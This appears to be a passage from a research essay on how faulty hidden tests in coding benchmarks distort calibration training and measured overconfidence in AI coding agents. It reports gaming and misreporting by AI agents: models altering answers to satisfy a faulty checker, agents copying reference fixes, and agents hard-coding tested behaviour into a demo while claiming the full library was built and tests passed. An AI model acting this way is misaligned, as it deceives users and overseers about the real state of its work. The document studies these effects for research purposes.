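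Egashira and colleagues argue that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, training there can do no more than plateau, because the model has no way around the error and never receives a useful signal. Gupta and Joshi list this among the known effects of false negatives, but Egashira and colleagues inferred it without running the experiment. The closest observation comes from the SWE-Gym runs by Zhang and colleagues, where the model rarely learned to pass the worst tests.

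Two more results in the survey concern errors shared by all attempts at a question. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, and their model still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent when rewards were accurate. In Plesner's study of programming tasks with tests, reversing the labels of whole groups of attempts at rates of up to 15 per cent lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing the labels of 10 per cent of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When a model is learning to solve problems, errors that affect a whole task may therefore do less harm than errors that affect individual attempts.

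### Why a calibration reward is more exposed

Zhang and colleagues explain why an unfair task can be mostly harmless under a pass-or-fail reward. If the tests reject every reasonable patch, all attempts score 0 and none is above or below the group's average, so the model learns nothing and the task only wastes computing time.

A calibration reward removes this protection. Under RLCR, a failed attempt earns −*q*², so attempts that all fail still receive different rewards if the model stated different probabilities. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a task whose tests reject them all:

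| Stated probability | Pass-or-fail reward | Compared with the group | RLCR reward | Compared with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.235 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.065 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.49 | +0.085 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | +0.215 |

GRPO then reinforces the attempts with low stated probabilities, even if all four patches are valid. The standard version also divides the differences in reward by their spread, so a small disagreement between attempts can have as much influence as a large one. Some trainers drop groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. This filter would remove the unfair task under a pass-or-fail reward, but it keeps the task once the calibration term makes the rewards differ.

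Tasks that never yield a pass may therefore do the most damage to self-assessment. If the model can recognise unfair tasks, it learns to report a low chance of passing only on those. Otherwise, it also lowers its estimates on sound tasks that resemble them, until lowering them further would lose as much reward on the sound tasks as it gains on the unfair ones.

This argument follows from the reward formula, but nobody appears to have tested it. All the experiments above train models to solve problems, mostly in mathematics and short programs. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 46 training studies, 44 of which used a Qwen model, and found none on tasks where an agent works in a software environment. Zhang and colleagues have since published one, but it used a pass-or-fail reward.

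The closest work on self-assessment has more reliable labels. Fan and colleagues trained stated confidence on DeepCoder, where tests should seldom reject a correct program. *Auto-Fill* (2026) trains specialist models to fill in missing values in tables. One of them does this by writing code, and its confidence depends on whether the code runs successfully. RLCR is an optional extra step, and its label records whether the predicted value equals the true one. Neither study isolates the effect of false negatives. A researcher could test it directly with little effort by taking DeepCoder, failing every correct program that has some harmless property, and comparing the trained model's stated confidence with the original labels.

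### Measuring calibration with faulty labels

Faulty labels distort measured calibration as well as training. In the running example, 90 per cent of the patches are valid but only 63 per cent pass the tests. A model that predicts 0.63 therefore looks perfectly calibrated even though its prediction is 27 points too low, and a model that correctly predicts 0.9 looks overconfident by 27 points.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study this problem for predictors in general, with medical experts and paid annotators in mind. They show that collecting more examples doesn't remove the bias, and averaging several annotators' labels or taking a majority vote may not either.

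They also tested the effect of recalibrating a predictor with faulty labels. Recalibration fits a function that converts a predictor's stated probabilities into better ones. They trained predictors on four datasets about people, on topics such as income and credit default, and simulated two to four annotators who mislabeled the examples at various rates. They then used three standard methods to recalibrate the predictors to the average of those labels. Measured against the original labels, calibration error rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method. On the mortgage dataset HMDA, it rose from 0.064 to between 0.114 and 0.153.

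Another of their experiments used real human mistakes from a set of animal and vehicle photographs, each labelled by three people. Recalibrating to the average human label cut the calibration error measured against those labels from 0.028 to 0.005, which would have looked like a clear improvement to anyone who had only the human labels. But the predictions got worse when measured against the reference labels.

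Correcting the labels for estimated error rates before recalibrating usually helped. With the best of the three methods, the error on HMDA fell to 0.008. But the correction assumes that, among examples with the same true label, the label error rate doesn't vary with the predictor's score. Overly specific tests break this assumption once a model has learned to recognise unfair tasks, because the valid patches it gives low scores are then the most likely to fail the tests.

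Studies of coding models don't usually make any such correction. *Self-Attribution Bias*, for example, treats the SWE-bench test results as ground truth. It also uses only issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, which probably raises the share of wrong labels, since unfair tests are more common among such tasks.

Hanada and Futami estimate unknown error rates by comparing labels for each example from several annotators who make mistakes independently. A patch normally has only one set of hidden tests. Rerunning those tests doesn't produce another independent label, because an overly specific test will reject the same valid patch every time.

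## How much measured overconfidence false negatives can explain

False negatives can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, so some of the overconfidence measured in coding agents could come from the tests. Data from Kaddour and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much, because OpenAI later audited the benchmark they used.

Three models attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and another copy of the same model reviewed each finished patch. The reviewer saw the task description and the repository with the patch applied. It could read and search files but not run code. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a 73 per cent chance of being correct, but only 35 per cent passed the hidden tests. The corresponding figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

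Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers to estimate "P(correct)" but scored the answers against whether the patch passed the tests. They describe passing tests as an objective criterion of success and report no check for unfair tests.

### The most that unfair tests could explain

In OpenAI's audit, AI agents judged 27.4 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks broken, and engineers 34.1 per cent. If every broken task among the 100 caused a valid patch to fail, then 27 to 34 of each model's failed patches were valid. Adding these to the patches that passed gives an upper limit on the share of valid patches.

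A less extreme estimate uses Aggarwal and Hu's regrading experiment, in which 61 per cent of the failed patches on flagged tasks passed after a model loosened the tests. If the same share of failed solutions to broken tasks were valid here, each model would gain 17 to 21 points instead of 27 to 34. The 61 per cent figure comes from different agents on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

| Per cent of patches | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
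|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Passed the hidden tests | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Valid, upper limit | 62–69 | 49–56 | 54–61 |
| Valid, middle estimate | 52–56 | 39–43 | 44–48 |
| Overconfidence left by the middle estimate, in points | 17–21 | 34–38 | 13–17 |

Even at the upper limit, GPT's average prediction is 4 points too high and Gemini's is 21 points too high. Claude's gap disappears if the engineers' count is right. Under the middle estimate, false negatives explain about half of the gap for GPT and Claude and a third of it for Gemini.

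The upper limit rests on three unlikely assumptions: that the models failed every broken task, that all their patches for those tasks were valid, and that every patch that passed was valid. OpenAI's count also includes tasks whose main fault is weak tests, which make a model look less overconfident than it is. Excluding those tasks lowers the engineers' count to 24.7 per cent and the upper limits to 60 per cent for GPT, 47 for Gemini and 52 for Claude, so all three models are overconfident.

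Two other assumptions could make the limit too low. The first is that the 100 tasks contain the same share of broken ones as the whole benchmark. A random sample could easily contain 43 broken tasks instead of 34, and GPT's limit would then be 78 per cent, above its average prediction. Gemini's would be 65 per cent, still 12 points below its average prediction. The second is that the remaining tasks have fair tests, although OpenAI reviewed only those its automatic filter had flagged.

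The middle estimate probably overstates how much of the overconfidence false negatives explain. It still assumes that the models failed every broken task, and the 61 per cent is an upper bound from stronger agents, whose failed patches are more likely to be valid. Weak tests also let wrong patches pass. If a fifth of the patches that passed were wrong, as other researchers found for top entries on SWE-bench Verified, the share of valid patches would fall by 7 percentage points for GPT, 4 for Gemini and 5 for Claude.

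### Miscalibration that doesn't depend on the tests

Some of the evidence holds whatever the correct labels are. If a model's predictions are calibrated, their average equals the share of attempts that succeed, however much information the model has when it makes them. Calibrated predictions about the same attempts should therefore have the same average at every stage of the work.

Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for predictions at several stages. One agent saw only the task and the repository before any work began, and others saw the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of an attempt. Another reviewed the finished patch and was told to look for bugs before making its prediction.

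| Average prediction, per cent | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway through | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Finished patch | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Finished patch, after hunting for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |

Claude's average estimate fell from 58 to 17 per cent during the same attempts, in answer to the same question. Whatever the true success rate, at least one of these averages is wrong by 20 points or more, so regrading the patches couldn't remove the error. The error isn't always overconfidence, since 17 per cent is below even the share of Claude's patches that passed. Gemini's average estimate of 99 per cent before starting is clearly overconfident, because it would be right only if 77 of Gemini's 78 failed patches were valid.

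Individual predictions support the same conclusion. The ordinary reviewers gave 72 per cent of the failing patches a probability of at least 0.7, which is about 155 of the 216 failures across the three models. Each model had 34 broken tasks, so at most 102 of the 216 failures were false negatives. Even if all 102 had received confident predictions, more than 50 confident predictions about invalid patches would remain.

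In one of the study's examples, a patch for the book catalogue OpenLibrary was supposed to add a new identifier to search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition to the list of fields the search fetches and gave the patch 85 per cent. The bug-hunting reviewer read further and found that the function that assembles the output never copies the new field into it, so the identifier would still be missing. It gave the patch 25 per cent, and the patch failed. If that reading of the code is right, no rewording of the task would have made the patch valid.

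False negatives affect which remedy for overconfidence looks best. For GPT, the bug-hunting prompt lowered predictions by about the same amount on passing and failing patches (11 and 12 points), so it didn't help distinguish good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues point out that rescaling the ordinary predictions to match the test results works better, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. But the rescaled predictions must average about 35 per cent, and if 52 to 56 per cent of GPT's patches were valid, those predictions would be about 20 points too low. Claude's bug-hunting reviewer still looks overconfident by 20 points against the test results, but under the middle estimate it would be almost exactly right on average.

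### How false negatives hide good judgement

A reviewer can be overconfident on average and still give good patches higher numbers than bad ones. The usual measure of this ranking ability is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every success above every failure gives 1. When reviewing finished patches, GPT scored 0.58, Gemini 0.51 and Claude 0.55, all close to chance.

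False negatives push this measure towards 0.5. Let *w* be the share of failed patches that are really valid, and suppose that the reviewer gives them the same spread of predictions as the patches that passed. When the comparison picks one of them as the "failure", the reviewer is comparing two valid patches and has an even chance of ranking either one higher. The result is

measured AUROC = (1 − *w*) × true AUROC + *w* × 0.5

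If 40 per cent of the solutions marked as failures are valid, a reviewer with a true AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. Its measured advantage over guessing falls by two fifths, even though it makes no additional mistakes.

False positives have a similar effect. If a share *v* of the patches that passed are invalid, and the reviewer gives them the same spread of predictions as other invalid patches, its advantage over guessing shrinks by the factor 1 − *w* − *v*. Working backwards from the measured scores gives a range of possible true ones:

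| AUROC for finished patches | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| True, if 40 per cent of failures are valid | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| True, if 20 per cent of passes are also invalid | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Forty per cent is a generous figure, since the middle estimate implies that 21 to 32 per cent of these models' failures were valid. GPT's reviewer may therefore be a moderately useful judge that scores poorly because of wrong labels. This can't be true of Gemini's reviewer, because labels would have to be wrong nearly half the time to reduce a true AUROC of 0.70 to 0.51. The measurements are also imprecise. With only 100 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT's score runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so sampling error alone could change the score by more than the correction does.

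### Descriptions written to match the tests

Agents still judge their own work badly on two newer benchmarks whose task descriptions come close to stating what the tests require. If unfair tests caused most of the poor self-assessment, it should largely disappear on these benchmarks.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 coding requests each. An agent builds on its own earlier code throughout a chain, starts each request in a fresh conversation, and never learns whether it passed. A language model wrote the description of each request from the tests the developers had added. The description had to name every public function the tests call and describe the behaviour they check, and nothing else. Three models from different families then compared each description with its tests. All three accepted three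 quarters of the descriptions at once. Two of them rewrote most of the rest until all three accepted them, and Cuadron and Gupta discarded those still in dispute.

The ten agents evaluated ran tests before 97 per cent of their submissions, but submissions made after a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3 per cent compared with 8.6 per cent). Agents also sometimes ignored direct evidence of failure. In at least 43 of 300 failed submissions from an earlier set of runs, a test that later failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's own test output, and was still failing the last time it appeared there.

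Submitting work only implies a claim that it is finished, so these figures don't measure overconfidence the way stated probabilities do. A failure rate below 9 per cent would even be compatible with well-founded confidence. A review experiment by Cuadron and Gupta gives more direct evidence. For each model, they paired 109 wrong implementations with correct ones that the same model had written for the same requests. All ten models then reviewed these implementations without knowing which model had written them. Unlike Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, they could write and run their own tests. They were right 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

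Seven of the ten reviewers accepted nearly everything, including 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. But they accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52 per cent of those by other models, even though no label identified which code was theirs. A model may therefore be more overconfident when judging its own code than its reviews of other models' code suggest.

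Pairing each wrong implementation with one that passed gives some protection against unfair tests, because it excludes tests that reject every possible solution. But a test could still accept one reasonable choice and reject another, in which case the implementation labeled wrong would be valid.

Cuadron and Gupta also estimated how many failures the tests caused. One model read all 4,787 failed requests from the agents' first attempts, and a second model reran the 1,733 that the first had attributed to the benchmark or couldn't explain. The second model confirmed that the test was stricter than the description, or contradicted it, in 795 cases, or 17 per cent of all failures, despite the effort to write descriptions that matched the tests. The figure is rough, because no human has checked it, and two models that labelled failures in an earlier round agreed on the cause only 55 per cent of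 the time.

A 17 per cent error rate among the implementations labelled wrong would hardly change the review results. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77 per cent of these implementations and about 92 per cent of the correct ones. If 17 per cent of those labelled wrong were valid and it accepted them as readily as other valid code, it would still have accepted about 74 per cent of the truly wrong ones.

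A stricter definition of fairness would raise the share of failures counted as unfair from 17 per cent to 40 per cent. It would include all 1,111 failures in which the agent broke something it had built for an earlier request and so failed a hidden test from that request. The agent could see the old code, but not the old description or its tests. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are markers that change how a function behaves, and a later request asked it to make them work together. After checking the project's history, it concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and changed the code so that two of them no longer worked alone, as the earlier description had required them to. Most maintainers would call that a mistake, since an engineer should preserve behaviour that already works unless told otherwise.

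*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the agent in one session, where it has already received the descriptions of all earlier stages. The benchmark has 73 tasks in four programming languages, and each task extends a single feature over 2 to 10 stages. Each stage's description includes a contract listing the names, constants and error messages a solution needs. The researchers scanned for names that appeared in the tests but not in the descriptions, ran several models on 100 candidate tasks, and studied the attempts. They excluded seven tasks, five of them because the tests for the complete feature required unspecified behaviour, and then checked the remaining tasks by hand.

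Agents ended 73.8 per cent of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7 per cent also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4 per cent pass rate across all stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing, 45.2 per cent passed the hidden tests.

Much of this weakness comes from errors that agents carried over from earlier stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code also passed the hidden tests 71.3 per cent of the time if the agent had passed the previous stage, but only 24.5 per cent of the time if it had failed that stage. An agent's own tests are therefore a fair guide when the earlier code is correct, but they rarely reveal errors in that code.

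Wang and colleagues also provide the best direct check of whether unfair tests explain the failures. They identified 239 stages in which the agent inherited no failed stage, tested every stated criterion and saw its own tests pass, but failed the hidden tests. The first author examined the first unmet expectation in each of 60 randomly chosen stages from this group. All 60 expectations had a basis in what the agent could see. The descriptions stated 34 outright and implied another 12, and the remaining 14 followed from the starting repository.

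One of the benchmark's creators found no unfair expectations among 60, so the true share in such stages is probably below about 5 per cent. But no one else checked them, and the creator already knew what each test expected. Finding support for a known requirement is easier than predicting it, and OpenAI's reviewers often disagreed about what an issue implied. Even so, 0 in 60 is far below the roughly 40 per cent of top agents' failures on SWE-bench Verified that were estimated to be valid patches.

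### When the model is too cautious

False negatives don't always exaggerate a model's errors. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied when agents stop working on SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers asked the open model Qwen3.6-27B whether to submit when it first saw its own tests pass. It said yes in 6 to 7 per cent of 439 cases. When it carried on, 61 to 72 per cent of its patches already passed the hidden tests.

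Some of the other patches may also have been valid, so here false negatives would hide part of the model's excess caution. The model was asked whether to submit, not whether its patch was correct, and it faced no penalty for continuing to work, so its answers don't measure confidence. But they show that an agent's reluctance to stop and its stated probability can suggest opposite conclusions about its confidence. The model's own tests weren't conclusive anyway, since Yang and colleagues found that the hidden tests failed in about 30 per cent of runs where the self-test passed.

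### Which part is real

Gemini is overconfident under every assumption considered here. GPT very probably is too, though perhaps only half as much as measured. Claude's average prediction for finished patches could be nearly right in the extreme case, but under the middle estimate it is still 13 to 17 points too high. Claude's predictions during the work also contradict one another. BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc make it unlikely that current agents would prove to be good judges of their code under fairer tests, although neither measures overconfidence in stated probabilities.

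Regrading the patches would replace these bounds with a measurement. Human reviewers could read the 216 failed patches from Kaddour and colleagues' study alongside the task descriptions and repositories, without seeing the test results or the models' predictions. They would also need to check the 84 patches that passed, because weak tests can pass invalid patches and make overconfidence look smaller than it is. If 30 per cent of GPT's 65 failures were valid, the uncertainty in its overall share of valid patches would be about 7 points either way, small enough to separate the middle estimate from both extremes.

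Future studies could also ask the model for two probabilities, one that the patch meets the description and one that it passes the hidden tests. A model could reasonably answer 0.9 and 0.5 if its fix is good but the tests might require an error message it couldn't guess. With a single probability, researchers can't tell whether a wrong prediction came from misjudging the code or the tests.

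## Learning to predict the grader instead of judging the code

A model that earns reward for predicting test results may get better at predicting the grader (the hidden tests and the program that runs them) without getting better at judging its code. The argument has four steps:

1. The reward depends on the label, not on whether the patch is valid.
2. On a faulty task, the label depends partly on a choice that the test's author made and the task description leaves open.
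3. A model can partly predict that choice.
4. Training therefore favours predicting it, both in the patch the model writes and in the probability it reports.

The RLCR formula has no term for validity, so the reward depends on the label. Other training schemes share this property. *ANTE* (2026) trains a coding agent to forecast the outcomes of its own steps, and a trusted forecast that comes true earns reward even if the forecast was that a check would fail. This is a reasonable way to teach an agent to anticipate events, but it rewards accurate forecasts whether or not the code is good. Studies of confidence often don't distinguish predicting test results from judging code. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), for example, uses coding tasks because unit tests offer "objective, deterministic ground-truth verification".

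The effect of the author's choice on the label depends on the model. On tasks with unfair tests, regrading changed about a fifth of the failed attempts from fail to pass for the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained, and up to 55 per cent for the stronger agents that Aggarwal and Hu studied. Predicting the author's choice is more useful for a strong model because its failures are less often caused by its code.

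### The pull on the patch

Suppose a user complains that a program's option has no effect. The plain reading is that the option should work, but the model suspects that the maintainers decided to remove it. It estimates that a patch that makes the option work has a 0.3 chance of passing, and a patch that removes it has a 0.7 chance.

When the model's reported confidence is calibrated, RLCR gives an average reward of *m*², where *m* is the chance of passing. The two patches average 0.09 and 0.49, so the model gets more than five times as much reward for departing from the user's words. Damani and colleagues call this preference for the answer most likely to pass the "correctness incentive", and it is desirable when the marking is right.

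An ordinary pass-or-fail reward pulls in the same direction, since the two patches would earn 0.3 and 0.7. The gain from switching readings is 0.4 under both rewards. In general, RLCR multiplies the ordinary gain by the sum of the two chances:

*m*₂² − *m*₁² = (*m*₂ − *m*₁)(*m*₂ + *m*₁)

| Chance of passing, user's reading | Chance of passing, tests' likely reading | Gain from switching, pass-or-fail reward | Gain from switching, RLCR |
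|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

RLCR therefore strengthens the incentive to write for the grader when both patches are likely to pass and weakens it when both will probably fail. The incentive exists even without a calibration reward.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this incentive could affect a model in training. In their runs on the original SWE-Gym tasks, 2,365 of the 3,840 groups of attempts had differing rewards, so GRPO could use them for training. About a fifth of those groups came from tasks that had unfair tests but that the model sometimes solved. When such tests accept some valid patches and reject others, training favours the patches that happen to match the unstated detail. They didn't measure how often a group's rewards differed for that reason rather than because some patches were wrong.

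### The pull on the report

A calibration reward adds an incentive to predict the grader even when the patch stays the same. Suppose a model always follows the user's words on ten ambiguous tasks, and only three of its patches pass the tests, though all ten may be equally valid. If it can't tell which three will pass, it does best by reporting 0.3 every time, for an average reward of 0.09. If it knows which tests fit the user's wording, it can report 1 for those three patches and 0 for the other seven, which raises its average reward to 0.30.

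The difference, 0.21, is the variance of the chance of passing across the ten tasks:

average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

Under a pass-or-fail reward, both models would earn 0.3, because knowing more about the tests doesn't raise the reward unless it changes the patch. RLCR rewards that knowledge even when the patch stays the same.

Rewarding a model for predicting the verdict also rewards knowledge about the code. On a task with fair and thorough tests, predicting the verdict is the same as judging the patch. The chance of passing depends on the chance that the patch is valid, so a model trained on a mixture of fair and faulty tasks scores best if it can both judge the code and predict the tests. It would learn to predict the grader instead of judging the code only if clues about the grader were much easier to learn, or if those clues predicted most of the labels by themselves.

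### Three ways to predict a test

A model can raise its chance of passing the tests by inferring the project's conventions, by guessing how developers usually make choices the task leaves open, or by recalling the actual fix. All three earn the same reward, but they aren't equally useful to a user.

Conventions can be found in the repository, and following them usually improves a patch and makes it more likely to pass. Zhang and colleagues don't count a test as unfair if the detail it requires can be found there too. Reading the code more carefully therefore can't solve the tasks they call faulty, and it can even hurt, as on django-16667, where following the natural convention led to failure.

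Guessing developers' habits can help when the answer isn't in the repository. For example, a developer who adds a function for reading type annotations might well call it `get_annotation`. Such a guess is harmless, but it doesn't help the user tell whether the diagram is right.

A model can recall the fix without making any judgement about the project. On django-14725, GPT-5.2 remembered the `edit_only` parameter from later versions of Django, although the task didn't mention it. It decided to implement the parameter and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model was evidently considering the grader as well as the user's request. OpenAI chose this example to illustrate contamination, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way.

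Recall of benchmark tasks is widespread. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorized details of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one Django task from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from an Astropy fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another Django fix from only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them, though OpenAI checked the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to pass a task if it had been in their training data, because the training gave them details that the description omits.

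Some choices are nearly impossible to predict without such memories. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes a training task whose test requires an output message containing a typo. Zhang and colleagues' model could write the code for one task from the Python library moto but couldn't guess what the test required. It failed all eight attempts, then passed seven of eight once the researchers added a sentence stating the missing requirement.

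A model may still recognise that it lacks a detail. Kaddour and colleagues describe a task to make the web browser qutebrowser support a new dark-mode setting in its Chromium-based rendering engine. An agent that had seen only the task and the repository put the chance of success at 45 per cent. It said the biggest risk was having to know the exact Chromium key without an external reference. Another agent reviewed the finished patch, found the logic sound and put the chance at 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

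The first agent may have judged the code problem well rather than predicted the grader. If Chromium doesn't recognise the key, the setting presumably won't work for the user either. Kaddour and colleagues describe the patch as incorrect, but it's unclear from the example whether the key caused the failure. A developer could have looked up the key, but no one could have looked up the name `get_annotation` before the pylint developers chose it.

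### How models adapt to a checker's quirks

Models change their answers to suit a faulty checker, at least on simple tasks. In another of their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. The Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model instead filled its responses with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

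Gupta and Joshi cite this result in their survey, along with a less artificial one. Models trained against Math-Verify, a widely used program for checking mathematical answers, learned to add `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that boxes the final answer. They credit this observation to *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a family of small models for checking answers. On stored answers to mathematics questions, Math-Verify was right 87 per cent of the time and the xVerify models about 95 to 96 per cent. Yet according to Gupta and Joshi, using xVerify as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. This may be because the model had already learned to avoid the formats that Math-Verify rejects.

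These adaptations were possible because the models sometimes produced an acceptable answer by chance, which training could then reinforce. If a model never happens to choose the name `get_annotation`, training has nothing to reinforce. A correct answer also stays correct when it is written in Chinese or put in a box, whereas matching the test on a faulty coding task can mean writing different software.

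The Qwen Team looked for similar behaviour on repository tasks. An automated review found "evaluator-aware patching" in 8.8 per cent of its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts, meaning that the agent considered hidden tests or the mechanics of grading when deciding on its final patch. In one example, while deciding whether to restore a test file it had changed, the agent considered whether the grader had patched the tests or would run its own.

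Attempts in which the agent thought about the grader passed 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for all attempts. The lower rate doesn't show that thinking about the grader was useless, because agents may do it mainly when they are stuck on a hard task. The category also includes reasoning about test files and submission, which has little to do with guessing an unstated requirement. The figures describe attempts by one model, so they don't show whether training made the behaviour more common.

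Agents that copied an actual solution usually passed. They retrieved one, such as the original pull request's changes, in 4.3 per cent of attempts, and 72.3 per cent of those attempts passed. After reinforcement learning without a monitor for such shortcuts, the model used one in 37.8 per cent of its attempts on three SWE-bench variants, and 28.6 per cent of all its attempts both used one and passed. This is the best evidence from repository tasks that a test-based reward can draw a model towards the developers' particular fix. But these agents looked the answer up instead of predicting it, and nobody asked them how confident they were.

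### What agents deliver when they can run the tests

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows how far an agent's claims can follow a test score, in an experiment that involved no training. Two commercial coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework and deliver it as a reusable library, a set of components that other programs can use. They could inspect and run the original table, so its intended behaviour was unambiguous.

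Ma and colleagues ran 222 tests of that behaviour against a small demonstration program that was supposed to use the library. In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. In six of those 12, the instructions explicitly described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

| | Without the tests | With the tests available |
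|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 12 |
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in 11 runs, 161 in the other |
| Runs in which the library lacked a tested feature or the demonstration bypassed it | 0 | 7 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent never ran the tests and produced a real library. In the seven runs with missing or bypassed features, the agents put the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration program. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was disabled, because the demonstration had its own copy. In a Claude run where the demonstration used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

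The agents' final messages didn't reveal the problem. One GPT agent reported that it had implemented the table, including sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed (the recorded score was 221). It had written a single 1,758-line file and no library. In another run, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

A correct library would have passed all of these tests, so the experiment isn't about false negatives. The agents could also run the tests instead of having to predict the results. But agents still presented passing the tests as completing the request, even though no calibration reward encouraged them to. The experiment had only 18 runs of one task, so it can't show how common this is, and the Claude agent did it in only two of its six runs with the tests.

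### What trained self-assessment has been seen to learn

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports the experiment closest to the argument's last step, though it didn't involve code. It used a Brier score against the final outcome to train the step-by-step confidence of a 7-billion-parameter model. On household chores in a text-based simulation, which were among the tasks, training cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

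Most of the improvement came from predicting which tasks the model would fail. The model could do this from the first step, before it had done any work. Distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task was much harder. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, a simple predictor using only step number and output length matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments.

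A reward for predicting outcomes can therefore teach a model to recognise difficult tasks more than to evaluate its own work. If the same happened on coding tasks with unfair tests, the model would learn which task descriptions tend to be followed by a failing label, whatever the quality of its patches. The study took its labels from simulated environments and assumed they were correct, so it doesn't show what happens when labels are wrong.

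Some evidence from untrained coding models is consistent with this. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that saw only the task and the repository ranked outcomes slightly better than agents that reviewed the finished patch, with an AUROC higher by 0.04 for GPT, 0.09 for Claude and 0.02 for Gemini. These differences are within the margin of error, but seeing the patch gave no visible advantage.

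The reward therefore certainly follows the label, and it is well documented that some labels depend on choices the task doesn't state. Researchers have observed models recalling such choices, and small models adapting their answers to a faulty checker. We can only infer that a calibration reward would shift a coding model's self-assessment from judging the code towards predicting the grader. No published experiment seems to have tested this with faulty code labels.

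A direct test would show a trained model the same patch twice, changing only the information about the grader. For the pyreverse task, one version could add that the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the patch lacks. If the model's stated probability that the diagram is correct falls in that version, it is at least partly predicting the grader's verdict. Running the same comparison before training would show whether the reward caused this.

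### What the user takes the number to mean

A user who reads "this works" takes it as a statement about the code. If the argument is right, training has made it a prediction of the grader's verdict, which can be very different. Suppose a model assigns a 95 per cent probability to its pyreverse patch drawing the right diagram, but only 10 per cent to its helper function having the name the tests require. The confidence report that scores best in training is then about 0.1. A user who took that as the chance that the patch works would reject a patch that is probably correct.

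Conversely, a model can correctly report a high chance of passing because it remembers the developers' fix, without having checked whether the code does what the user asked. The user would mistake the high number for the result of a careful review.

When a model is trained to predict whether its code will pass hidden tests, the confidence it reports can mislead users, even though it isn't lying in the ordinary sense. Better calibration against the test results wouldn't correct this. A private project may have no hidden tests, so the number would refer to an event that never happens. Habits learned in training could still affect the number. For example, the model might report low confidence whenever a request leaves a function's name open, even though the user doesn't care about the name.

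A written explanation can separate doubts that a single number combines. The qutebrowser agent's remark about the missing key was more useful than its 45 per cent estimate, because a developer could have looked up the key. RLCR already has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a number. But the reward scores only the answer and the number, so it doesn't ensure that the analysis gives the real reasons for the model's uncertainty.

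### When guessing unstated intent is useful

One can reply that a model learning to anticipate the tests is learning to anticipate what people want, as good engineers do. Users rarely state everything they need, and a contributor who does only what an issue literally says will often disappoint the maintainers. The Qwen Team similarly observes that the real intent behind a task can depend on project conventions and maintainers' expectations that the description leaves out.

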